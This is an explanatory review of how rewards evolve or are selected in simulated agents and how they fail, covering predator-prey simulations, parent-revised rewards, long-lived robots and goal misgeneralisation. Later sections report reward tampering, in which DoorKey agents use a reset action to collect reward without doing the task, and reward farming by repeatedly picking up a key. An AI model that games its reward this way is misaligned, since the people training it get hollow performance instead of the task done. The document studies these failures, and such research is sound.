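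They found that rewards could capture this kind of knowledge. The learned rewards also remained useful when the effects of actions changed or a different learning algorithm was used, while inherited policies transferred badly. A policy specifies which action to take, so it fails if the actions change their effects, but a reward gives the agent a goal that it can learn a new way to reach. However, an inherited reward does nothing until the agent has had time to learn from it.

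The optimal reward equation applies less directly to work since 2025. Kanagawa and Doya's world has no explicit fitness measure F(h), and Bailey's agents change their rewards during their lifetimes. *Habitats* selects its reward programs without a task, so the equation cannot be used to rank them until someone chooses a task.

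## What rewards evolve when survival is the only test

In a world with implicit fitness, the experimenter writes only the rules for eating, ageing, dying and giving birth, then releases agents with nearly random rewards. Agents that learn from their rewards to feed themselves tend to leave more descendants, so those rewards spread. After a few hundred generations, the experimenter looks at which rewards remain. Some make obvious sense, such as a reward for food, but others look like mistakes, such as a reward for burning energy or approaching a predator.

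### Rules for birth and death

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) simulated a single species before they added predators. Round agents use two motors to move around a walled arena, and they eat food by touching it with their front side. Each piece adds 1 unit of energy. An agent burns 0.001 units per step at rest and about 0.0033 when it runs its motors as hard as it can.

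Death and birth happen at random, with probabilities that depend on energy. For an agent of age t with energy e, the probability of dying in a given step is

h = 0.01 / (1 + 0.02 exp(0.2e)) + 0.0000002 exp(0.000004t)

The first term represents hunger and is close to 1% per step for an agent with no energy and almost zero for an agent with plenty. The second represents ageing and grows exponentially, so even an agent that never went hungry would have only about a 7% chance of reaching a million steps.

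The probability of giving birth in a given step is

b = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1e))

The birth rate rises from 0.0002 at zero energy to a maximum of 0.0004. (The published formula lacks the minus sign needed for this increase, but according to the text, births rise with energy.) A parent gives 40% of its energy to the child, so each birth brings the parent closer to starvation.

The agent learns from a separate quantity, its internal reward:

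r = w_food · n + 0.01 · w_act · |a|

Here n is the number of pieces of food the agent ate in that step, and |a| is the size of its motor output. The weights w_food and w_act are inherited and stay fixed for life. The agent can sense its energy level, but it receives no reward for having energy, staying alive or reproducing. If a high w_food leads to more descendants, only selection can make it more common.

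A child's weights are its parent's plus random noise. The noise is usually tiny, but about one birth in 80 shifts a given weight by more than 1, on a scale from −10 to 10. The first agents have weights close to zero.

### A reward for burning energy

Kanagawa and Doya ran this world five times for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, and examined the last 5,000 agents of each run. The food weight was positive for almost all of them, and usually above 4. If the sign in each run had been random, the chance of all five being positive would have been 1 in 32.

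The evolved reward weight on movement differed across the five runs. In three runs it was slightly negative, which works like fatigue and saves energy. In the other two it was large and positive, so agents earned reward for pushing hard whether or not there was food ahead.

This is wasteful because the energy from one piece of food lasts an idle agent 1,000 steps and a fully active one about 300. The movement reward can also outweigh the food reward. Suppose both weights are 5 and the motor output has a size of 1, which is a gentle push. The agent earns 0.05 per step for moving, or 50 over 1,000 steps. In that time an average agent eats once, earning 5.

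Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the movement reward helps young agents. A newborn has a random network and may not find food for a long time, and a positive movement weight gives it a reason to move until it does. This is plausible because agents lived 6,310 steps on average and updated their networks once every 1,024 steps, so a typical agent updated its network only about six times in its life. A push to explore may be worth the extra energy for an agent that dies while it is still a beginner, but it hinders a skilled forager, and the weight cannot change as the agent grows up. Kanagawa and Doya suggest letting rewards develop between childhood and adulthood, but they did not test whether removing the movement reward from older agents would help.

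Chance is another possible explanation. When Kanagawa and Doya applied their mutations without selection, the weights first bunched around zero and then spread towards all four corners of the possible range. A large positive movement weight in two runs out of five is therefore not surprising in itself. Unselected mutation would not explain why positive weights grew large while negative ones stayed small, but five runs are too few to settle whether chance was the cause.

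### Easy food, moving food and poison

Kanagawa and Doya then changed the size of the arena and the placing of the food, but kept the food supply the same:

| Arena | Average lifetime, in steps | Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Evolved food weight | Evolved movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear tendency |
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | Large and positive | Large and positive, or slightly negative |
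| Large | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Like the baseline, but a little lower |
| Food clustered in the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Food cluster that moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.96 | Like the baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

The small arena has three quarters of the baseline's floor space, yet its agents lived 19 times as long. Food was so easy to find that an agent could do well with almost any reward, and the reward weights hardly evolved. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to weak selection. Slow turnover probably contributed too. The population was capped at 200, so long-lived agents left little room for births, and fewer births meant fewer mutations.

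The moving cluster is more informative about the movement reward. Its agents lived about as long and ate about as much as the baseline agents, so the world was no harsher, but the wasteful positive mode disappeared. When food is scattered evenly, an agent that moves at random will find some. When all the food is in one corner, most random movement is useless and the agent has to learn where to go. The positive movement reward thus seems to depend on food being spread widely enough for undirected movement to find it.

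In further runs, the arena also held poor food, which gave only 0.2 units of energy. The evolved weight for normal food was always large and positive, while the weight for poor food ranged from negative to positive. A negative weight for poor food could be useful, since it would steer agents towards normal food.

The reward for poisonous food is harder to explain. Its weight was positive in most runs, even though the food took energy away (0.4 units in one part of the paper and 0.6 in another). But the harm was small. The arena held up to 120 pieces of normal food and 40 of poison. For every four pieces eaten in that proportion, an agent would gain 3 units from the normal food and lose at most 0.6 to the poison, or a fifth of what it gained. Agents with a positive reward for poison survived on the normal food.

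### Prey that approach predators

In their later study, Kanagawa and Doya put up to 450 prey and 50 predators in a larger square arena. Prey eat food, which reappears at a rate of one piece every two steps. Predators are 1.4 times as wide, eat only prey, and gain 60% of the victim's energy. Both species use the same form of reward:

r = w_eat · n + 0.01 · w_act · m + 0.1 · w_prey · s_prey + 0.1 · w_pred · s_pred

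Here m is the motor output as a fraction of its maximum. The two s terms measure how close the nearest visible prey and predator are, from 0 when none is in range to 1 at contact. A prey agent with a w_pred of −20 loses 1 unit of reward for every step in which its predator term is 0.5. Kanagawa and Doya call a negative w_pred fear. Prey cannot learn this fear from experience, because they stop learning once a predator eats them.

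In five runs of the default world, each with a different random seed and lasting 10.24 million steps, the prey went through 473 to 501 generations and the predators through only 47 to 59. Both species evolved a strongly positive reward weight for eating. Prey also evolved a positive weight for movement in every run, while the sign of the predators' movement weight varied between runs.

Fear became the dominant trait in three of the five runs. In seeds 2 and 4, most prey had a positive weight for seeing predators, so they earned reward for staying close to the animals that ate them. Prey in these runs also evolved a strong positive weight for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya propose that living in groups had replaced individual escape as the prey's protection.

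In seed 1, the family tree of the prey forked at around 5 million steps. Prey on one branch mostly had positive weights for predators and for other prey, and lived in larger groups. Prey on the other branch had negative weights for predators, or fear, lived in smaller groups or alone, and turned more sharply when a predator was near. The two branches coexisted for millions of steps, until the fearful branch overtook the social one between 8 and 9 million steps. In the other four runs, prey with positive weights for predators also coexisted with prey that had negative ones.

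Different rewards produced different behaviour, and neither branch quickly wiped out the other. The measurements cover group size and turning but not how often predators caught members of each branch, so they do not establish that grouping protected the agents.

The prey's rewards also seem to have affected the predators'. In most runs predators evolved a positive weight for seeing prey, but in seeds 2 and 4 it stayed near zero, perhaps because predators have little need of a reward for finding prey that come to them.

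### Big mouths and rich food

A predator with a wider mouth doesn't have to line up as precisely with its prey. With wider mouths, the average prey population fell from 398 to 331, and the surviving prey had stronger fear and a stronger attraction to one another. One would expect both increases if predators were driving them.

When predators had the widest mouths, their average reward weight for eating became negative, although eating was their only source of energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this restraint keeps predators from wiping out their food supply. In one run, the predators had high weights for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population crashed, and the predators died out after 2 million steps.

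The problem with that explanation is that a greedy mutant among restrained predators would eat more and leave more offspring, at least at first, even though restraint helps all the predators in the arena. The averages may show restraint partly because Kanagawa and Doya left out the run that went extinct, so the remaining five were the ones in which greed had not destroyed the population. A wide mouth may also weaken selection on the eating reward, if it lets a predator catch enough prey by bumping into them.

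A richer food supply produced fewer prey and more predators, yet most of the prey had a positive weight for predators. Extinctions were also frequent in that condition, and the result comes from 5 of 13 runs. When food was scarce, more prey evolved a negative weight for other prey, presumably because they compete for the same food.

### No fear of pitfalls

Kanagawa and Doya also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from any agent that touched them. The agents never evolved a fear of the pitfalls. In all five runs that avoided extinction, the weight for seeing one became positive.

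The likely reason is that food piled up around the pitfalls. New food appeared everywhere, and agents ate what fell on the safe parts of the floor but tended to leave what fell near a pitfall, so a pitfall was a good sign of food. One collision cancels the energy from ten pieces of food, so approaching a pitfall is worthwhile if an agent collects more than ten extra pieces per collision. Many agents died close to the pitfalls, but some survived three or four collisions.

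Predators move, hunt, kill outright and multiply when prey are plentiful, while pitfalls do none of these things and also attract food. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that hunting, lethality and changing predator numbers all strengthen the evolution of fear, but the experiment cannot show which matters most because the two dangers differ in all these ways at once. A run with deadly pitfalls, or with harmless ones that don't attract food, would help separate their effects.

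### Rewards that parents revise

In both of these worlds, a child's reward differs from its parent's only by chance. Bailey replaced this random mutation with a rule called RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), which uses the mother's experience. Bailey's agents, called Ents, live in a simulated three-dimensional landscape, where they eat plants, meet to reproduce and die after at most 200 seconds unless their genes change. Their reward is a sum of seven parts, each weighted by a coefficient, including food eaten, offspring produced, pain and coins collected.

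A newborn inherits each coefficient from its mother, along with an expectation of how much reward that part should have brought in by each age. RULE then works as follows:

1. During life, the Ent keeps a running total of the reward it has received from each part.
2. When it becomes a mother, it compares each total with the inherited expectation for its current age.
3. If the total is higher than expected, it raises that coefficient and that expectation by a fixed step. If the total is lower, it reduces both by a fixed step.
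4. Its child inherits the revised coefficients and expectations.

Suppose an Ent expects 6 units of reward from coins by the age of 80 seconds and has received 9. Its child inherits a slightly higher reward for coins. This rule gives children more reward for whatever their mothers did unusually often, whether or not it benefited the mothers.

Survival affects the average coefficient through the number of births. If 60 births out of 100 are to mothers that earned less than expected from coins and 40 are to mothers that earned more, the average coefficient falls by a fifth of a step. Bailey compares this to a majority vote. The Ents also share a single policy, so an Ent with an unusual coefficient does not learn its own behavior. Its reward is one of many influences on how the shared policy is trained.

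The design compares rewards rather than actions, which is a weakness. A child with a lower coefficient gets less reward from the same number of coins, so it can fall short of the inherited expectation while behaving exactly like its mother. One change may then lead to further changes in the same direction for a while. Bailey keeps the coefficient for pain fixed as a reference point for the others.

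### Coins, vitamins and poison

Coins have no use in Bailey's main experiment. Ents begin with a reward of 0.3 for collecting one, the same as the coefficient for food, and picking up coins costs them time and energy. A supply of up to 30 coins every 10 seconds did no harm to the population, but a supply of 50 or more always destroyed it. Bailey then raised the supply steadily from 10, reaching either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds:

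| Rewards | What else could change | Populations that survived the slower rise | Populations that survived the faster rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed | Body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed | Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Fixed | Policy and body genes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Revised by RULE | Policy | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Revised by RULE | Policy and body genes | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

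All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out. Continued learning alone delayed the collapse by more than half, but the Ents kept collecting coins. With RULE, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.03. The surviving Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer neglected food to get them.

According to Bailey, an Ent could have earned more total reward under the original coefficients by collecting fewer coins, because it could have eaten more, had more offspring and avoided the penalty for an early death. The Ents did not discover this before the population collapsed, so the failure was partly due to what they had learned. Lowering the coin reward made the better behaviour easier to find.

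Bailey next changed what coins did. When they were "vitamins" that added energy and raised the chance of reproducing, all 12 populations survived. The reward for collecting them rose to its maximum of 1, and the reward for ordinary food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and 0.04 with weak ones, as the Ents came to live largely on vitamins. When coins were a weak "poison" with the opposite effects, the reward for collecting them fell to 0.01, and 9 of 12 populations survived a slow increase in supply. All 12 populations died when the poison was stronger and its supply increased faster.

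A last test used Ents that had never encountered a coin and had a reward of only 0.001 for collecting one. When useless coins appeared, that reward stayed near zero. When vitamins appeared, a few Ents picked some up by accident, and the reward climbed to 1 over about 15,000 seconds. RULE could increase this reward only because Bailey had already included a term for such items, and it cannot add a reward for something the designer left out.

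### Why odd rewards survive

These experiments suggest that a reward with no obvious benefit may persist for several reasons. The positive reward for movement may be useful to short-lived learners, like the reward for variety in Singh and colleagues' foraging test, but the other cases need different explanations.

When selection is weak, a reward can drift, or change by accumulated chance. Drift is the best explanation for the weights in the small arena, where food was plentiful, and probably for the poison weights too. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, point out that drift and relaxed selection are standard parts of evolutionary theory, although people often treat evolution as if it only optimised. Repeated runs can expose drift. When Bailey let the Ents' body genes evolve in ten identical worlds, some genes rose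 in some runs and fell in others. Only the genes that moved the same way in every run, such as the one for maximum body size, are good evidence of selection.

Different rewards may also produce the same behaviour, in which case selection does not favour one over another. Food and movement weights of 4 and −0.1 have the same best policy as weights of 8 and −0.2, because the two rewards differ only in scale. The weights can therefore drift far without changing what a well-trained agent does. Likewise, a weight of zero for poor food and a mildly negative one may both produce agents that go for normal food. In such cases, the difference between the weights is not meaningful.

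Whether a reward is good or bad can also depend on what the other agents do, so a researcher can't always calculate its value from one agent alone. Food remained around the pitfalls because most agents had eaten elsewhere. If every agent headed for the pitfalls, the surplus would disappear and the same reward would lead to injury for little food. Biologists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a trait's success depends on how common it is. It may explain why social and fearful prey coexisted for so long, since Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a strategy can do well by differing from the majority.

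Finally, the world may have changed since selection shaped the reward. A reward of 0.3 for coins was harmless when there were 10 coins but deadly when there were 50. The population itself can also cause the change. In one predator-prey run, the numbers of both species rose and fell over about a million steps, roughly 50 generations for the prey but only five for the predators. Some of the predators' rewards may therefore have been adapted to a phase that had already passed.

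More than one of these causes can operate at once, and the final weights alone are rarely enough to tell which. Poison weights that were positive in most runs could have resulted from drift or from some benefit that nobody has identified.

### What divergence means without a formula

Researchers can compare a written fitness measure with an agent's internal reward to see where they differ. When fitness is implicit, there is no formula to compare with the reward, but there is still a standard. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes simulated controllers that receive no reward or score. A controller's lifetime runs down 20 times more slowly near food, and when it ends, a mutated copy of a living controller takes over the body. Shkolnikov acknowledges that survival still acts as a fitness criterion for the population, even though no controller receives it as a goal.

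Divergence can mean that an agent's reward leads it to leave fewer descendants than another available reward would have in the same place, at the same time and among the same neighbours. The neighbours matter because of frequency dependence, which means that the best available reward in one population can do poorly in another where different rewards are common. Even when a reward is derived from fitness by formula, someone has to decide what to count. The formula in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), for example, rewards an agent for every living relative.

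It also matters whose survival is measured. The greedy predators probably bred well for a time and then died out together. Bailey judges RULE by whether the population lasts, but births and deaths select among individuals and families. A reward can help an agent's own descendants over ten generations but ruin the whole population over a hundred, and "fitness" can refer to either result.

Even without a fitness formula, the designer still influences what evolves. Kanagawa and Doya chose the rates at which agents used energy so that populations would last. Doubling the energy used for movement led to extinction in all ten of their trial runs. Early in Bailey's work, a sign error in the calculation of energy used for movement meant that Ents gained energy by travelling backwards, and they learned to race backwards in tight circles instead of eating. This behaviour succeeded under the rules of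 the simulated world, but that world was not the one Bailey had meant to build.

Claims that survival cannot be gamed need some caution. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) describes AI agents that train themselves under selection for a single resource, the storage space that could hold copies of an agent or its training data. The paper argues that this ties selection to physical properties of the environment rather than to proxy signals that a model could exploit. But someone still has to decide which resource counts and how an agent can obtain it. In Shkolnikov's first world, controllers were selected for staying near food and were supposed to use their sensors. Instead, they evolved a nearly constant backward push that exploited the way the simulated body steered. A hand-built controller that used the sensors did better, so the push was not the best way to survive.

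Some writers argue that goals must come from survival. Heylighen argues that a living thing must keep producing its own parts or die, and that good and bad originate in the difference between what helps and what hinders this. Hamidi and Deacon reach a similar view by asking where rewards come from. In engineering, a person supplies them, while in theories based on the body's internal balance, reward comes from keeping quantities such as temperature near a set point. Evolution supplies the set points, but it can begin only once there are things that maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon therefore trace reward back to self-persistence, and describe an agent whose reward comes from an engineer as having borrowed its standard of success.

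They also treat survival as a minimum that an agent must meet, rather than a quantity to maximise, and a single reward may be unable to express such a minimum. Suppose foraging all day brings in 10 units of food with a 20% risk of death, resting brings in nothing at no risk, and the agent can accept a risk of 10%. It should forage on half of its days, chosen at random. Now give it a reward of 1 per unit of food and a penalty for death. If the penalty is below 50, foraging every day is best, and if it is above 50, resting every day is best. At exactly 50, all mixtures of the two are equally good, so no penalty makes foraging half the time the single best policy.

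This helps explain why so many different rewards can persist, because any reward that keeps agents above the minimum may be enough. But it only partly fits the simulations. In Kanagawa and Doya's worlds, extra energy keeps raising the chance of a birth, and families compete for limited space and food, so an agent that merely gets by can still lose out to one that does better.

Rewards that evolve through survival alone are not necessarily accurate. Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved under nothing but birth and death, and many of them still had a reward for eating poison. It can also be hard to tell from a reward why it evolved. Bailey imagines a population whose reward for eating rises to the maximum because heavy eating starves out a second species that competes with it for space. An observer who read the reward coefficients would conclude that the population needed food, but heavy eating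 was an advantage because it freed up space.

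## How an evolved signal fails outside the conditions that selected it

Selection corrects a flaw in a reward signal only if the flaw reduces the number of offspring some agent leaves. A flaw can therefore persist if it misleads agents only in places no ancestor visited, at ages no ancestor reached, or through actions no ancestor could take. The staring forager had such a flaw. Its signal evolved on a floor without glass cases, where a reward for seeing food worked as well as a reward for eating it.

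A signal may still work in new conditions that resemble the old ones. The reward that Sorg and colleagues tuned for a dark room also worked well after a fan replaced the room. But selection doesn't guarantee this, and some signals have failed badly when experimenters lengthened the agents' lives, gave them a new action or changed their surroundings.

### Lives longer than selection tested

Auto-teaching robots learn for as long as they run, because a fixed inherited network keeps supplying targets for their motor outputs. In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag evolved such robots using short lifetimes and then let them run for longer.

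The task was Nolfi and Parisi's search for a hidden target, using simulated Khepera robots in a 60 by 20 cm arena. Each robot lived for ten trials of up to 500 steps. It scored 500 − t for a trial if it reached the target at step t, and nothing if it hit a wall. The walls again changed colour with each generation. Over 11 runs, the best scores levelled off at about 2,500, half of the theoretical maximum.

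Godzik and colleagues then ran the evolved robots, whose ancestors had lived for only ten trials, for 1,000 trials with learning still switched on. Most of them began to hit the walls repeatedly. The best robots crashed in 400 trials on average, and the best single robot crashed in 142. That robot avoided the walls for the first 300 trials but rarely found the target after the tenth. Another began to crash immediately after the tenth trial.

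As a made-up example, suppose a robot avoids walls well if its turning output near a wall is between 0.3 and 0.55. During evolution, each robot lives for ten trials. It starts with an output of 0.3 and an inherited target of 0.9, and each trial closes 5% of the remaining gap between them. After ten trials the output is 0.54, so the robot avoids walls well all its life. If it runs for 50 trials instead, the output reaches 0.85 and the robot turns far too sharply. A target of 0.5 would have kept the output in the good range indefinitely, but would have given little selective advantage in a ten-trial life.

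Longer lives during evolution would expose more of these robots, but Godzik and colleagues dismiss a tenfold increase as totally unrealistic, since every candidate would take ten times as long to test. They replaced the teaching outputs with predictions instead:

1. A control network turns the readings of four sensors into commands for two motors.
2. A second network uses those commands, and the control network's internal activity, to predict the next sensor readings.
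3. At the next step, the robot compares the prediction with the actual readings.
4. The error adjusts the connections in both networks.

Evolution sets the starting values of all 101 connection weights. The sensors provide the correct values for the network's predictions at every step, whether in trial 9 or trial 900, whereas nothing checks an auto-teaching robot's targets during its life. The weights also stop changing when the predictions are right. For example, when the robot is far from any obstacle, the network correctly predicts readings near zero and its weights stay the same.

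The predicting robots evolved about as fast as the auto-teaching ones and lasted much longer. Godzik and colleagues tested the best robot from each of 11 runs for 1,000 trials, changing the colour of the walls every ten trials. Eight never crashed, even when the test continued to 50,000 trials. The other three began to hit dark walls after 700 to 800 trials.

A robot can predict accurately and still drive badly. After 100 trials with only white walls, which the sensors detect from further away than dark ones, some robots crashed as soon as the walls turned dark. They crashed less often over the next 900 trials and not at all in the last 100. Because the prediction error includes no penalty for crashing, Godzik and colleagues could not explain why the robots recovered.

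### A reward the agent can collect without doing anything useful

A new action can separate a signal from the outside world altogether. The clearest tests use a drive-reduction reward, which pays an agent for relieving its needs, much as eating relieves hunger. Each need h is a number from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.5, may grow a little at every step, and falls when the agent does whatever relieves it. The total drive V is

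V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + …

where each w is the weight of one need. The reward for a step is

r = V before the step − V after the step

Over an episode these differences cancel in pairs, so the total reward is V at the start minus V at the end. If all the weights are positive, V cannot fall below zero, so no behaviour can earn more than the starting value of V. With three needs of weight 1, that limit is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

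Some researchers have proposed bounded rewards like this one as a safer target, because an agent can gain only a limited amount by exploiting them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested the idea in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. A fast finish earns a task reward of almost 1. The agents also had hand-designed needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Some had an extra action that set all three needs to zero.

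Under the formula, the reset action makes V zero, so the reward for that step equals the entire current drive. On the first step that is 0.75, which the agent would otherwise have to get by exploring, finding the key and opening the door. Metoyer calls this reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues' term for interfering with the reward function or its inputs. Here the agent alters the needs from which the program computes the reward.

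Resetting repeatedly gives the agent no further net reward. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, it reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, by which time the agent has lost 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 in reward. The next reset returns about the same amount. The best policy is therefore to reset once or twice and also walk to the goal. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the maze and found that this policy received a reward of at least 1.46 on every one, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for any behaviour that never reached the goal.

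The agents did not learn the best policy. They solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without it. Agents with the reset action still picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%.

In one set of DoorKey runs, 11 of 20 agents learned the task from the task reward alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but then adding the reset action lowered it to 1. A penalty of 0.1 per reset brought the number back to 20, while a penalty of 0.01 raised it only to 3.

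Metoyer offers an untested explanation. An agent that picks among its seven actions at random resets its needs on one step in seven, which probably keeps them low throughout. It may therefore collect nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything, and the many small rewards for relief may obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal.

When the needs grew quickly, many agents without the reset action exploited them in another way. They repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, because each pick-up relieved a need. Metoyer calls this farming. It is reward hacking without tampering, because it works through events in the world rather than by altering the reward's inputs. Farming also earned low reward, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum.

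### Selecting the reward did not protect it

A person designed those needs, and selection might have produced more robust ones. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested this by searching for drive-reduction rewards built on four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Each event has a weight, an amount of relief, and a rate at which the need grows back, so 12 numbers define a reward.

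One search used CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that samples each generation from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best candidates. It tested 12 generations of ten candidates. The other search drew 120 candidates at random. Agents trained with each candidate on two tasks, using three random seeds per task, for a total of 1,440 training runs. Agents then trained with the three best candidates from each search, using ten new seeds per task, which brought the total to 1,560.

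The score was the average success rate over the whole of training, so an agent that learned early scored higher than one that learned late. (This is the mean area under the learning curve.) After the search, Metoyer tested the best reward from each method on both search tasks and on KeyCorridorS3R2, a task that had played no part in it. The table gives the average score and, in brackets, how many of 20 agents learned to solve the task reliably:

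| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey (used in search) | UnlockPickup (used in search) | KeyCorridorS3R2 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Best from random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| None | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

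The reward found by CMA-ES transferred to the new task, where it clearly beat the novelty bonus, the random-search reward and no added reward. But only 4 of 20 agents using it solved the task, compared with all 20 using the hand-designed needs. Metoyer had built the events that mattered on this task, picking up the key and opening the locked door, into the hand-designed reward. On UnlockPickup, where the hand-designed reward had to rely on general events, it did much worse than the searched rewards.

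The searched reward may have fallen short because it rewarded only the first pick-up, the first drop and the first door or box of each episode. With its numbers, one event emptied each of those needs, and they never grew back. That suited the two search tasks, which both involve a short sequence with a key and a door. KeyCorridorS3R2 has several closed doors, so an agent may have used up its door reward before it reached the locked one. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

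Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and a free reset action, which agents did not have during the search. The four weights were 0.554, 0.632, 0.966 and 0.406, so the starting drive was their sum times 0.5², or about 0.64. Because this number was positive, a reset on the first step would be rewarded, and Metoyer predicted in advance that learning would collapse. The average score was 0.829 without the action and 0.136 with it, and the number of agents that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents with no added reward had scored 0.286.

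The search could have found a reward that was resistant to the reset. Suppose picking up and opening each have a weight of 0.5, dropping has a weight of −1 and new views have none. A reset at the start then yields 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.25 = 0, while the first pick-up and the first door can still yield up to 0.125 each. The drawback is that this reward penalizes dropping things. Because the search included no reset action, resistance to it gave no fitness advantage to offset that drawback.

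### Selection on lucky scores

Chance also affects which signal is selected. A candidate's score depends partly on its agents' random starting weights and the mazes they encounter, so the top scorers tend to be lucky as well as good, and their scores tend to drop on a fresh test. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose 120 candidates all have a true score of 0.5, and chance gives their measured scores a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score will still average about 0.63, but the candidate that earned it will average about 0.5 when tested again.

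All three of the best CMA-ES rewards fell when Metoyer re-tested them on new seeds:

| Candidate | Score in the search | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, first | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES, second | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES, third | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search, first | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search, second | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search, third | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The winner's curse could explain the first three rows but not the last three, because the random search also picked the best of 120, so its scores should have fallen too. Metoyer points out that candidates tested together shared the same few seeds, so some groups may have had easier seeds than others. Whatever the cause, the order reversed on the new seeds, with every random-search finalist finishing above every CMA-ES finalist. A researcher who trusted the search scores would have chosen a worse reward and overestimated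 it by 0.12.

Godzik and colleagues had a similar problem with their robots, whose scores depended heavily on where the robot and the target started. When they retested the best robots of the last generation over ten trials, none came close to its earlier score. They could match those scores only by testing each robot ten times and keeping the best result.

### New surroundings

Environments used to evaluate a reward can shape it even if the agent never trains in them. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents with simulated bodies in a few environments and used the evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES to adjust the training reward. They scored each adjusted reward by how well the resulting agent did in a larger set of environments with different dynamics. Agents trained on the adjusted reward did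 better in a third, unseen set of environments than agents trained on the original reward.

Success in several environments doesn't guarantee success in the next one. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes whole learning programs, not just rewards, that evolved on one movement task and were then tested on others. A program that evolved on a simple walking task beat the standard baseline on seven of eight other tasks but did clearly worse than it on a hopping task.

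A change of surroundings can also expose a fault in what the agent has learned, even when its reward is correct. In the standard example of this goal misgeneralisation, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the coin and running to the right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

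When the end wall was then made passable, the agents ran through it all 114 times they reached it. Yet their value estimates were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when a coin was in view. Training had produced a policy of going right and value estimates that favoured the wall, and these matched neither the reward nor each other.

In another test, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use.

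Varying the training levels helps, but some tasks need more variation than others. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. A version of the keys and chests task needed a similar proportion, while a third task needed only about 1%.

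Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this failure can occur when exceptions are rare. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce that mouse. The same arithmetic applies to selection between lives. If one forager in 100 ever met a glass case, a reward for staring would lower average fitness by at most 1%, which the noise in the scores could easily hide.

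In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examine what agents pursue when training leaves the choice open. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, using 276 different pairs, and fitted a model that gave each object a single score per agent, much like a chess rating. On pairs held back from the fitting, the scores were about 90% accurate in predicting which object the agent would choose more often, though nothing in training required such consistent preferences.

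Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a different maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The feature an agent adopts as its goal therefore depends on details of the set-up. It also depends on the agent's history. Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward.

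### A wrong reward or a wrongly learned goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct throughout, and an agent that ran past the coin received none. The agent had learned the wrong goal. The staring forager, by contrast, inherited a reward signal that rewarded the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these two failures by the agent's score on its reward, which is low when the agent has learned the wrong goal and high when it exploits a badly specified reward.

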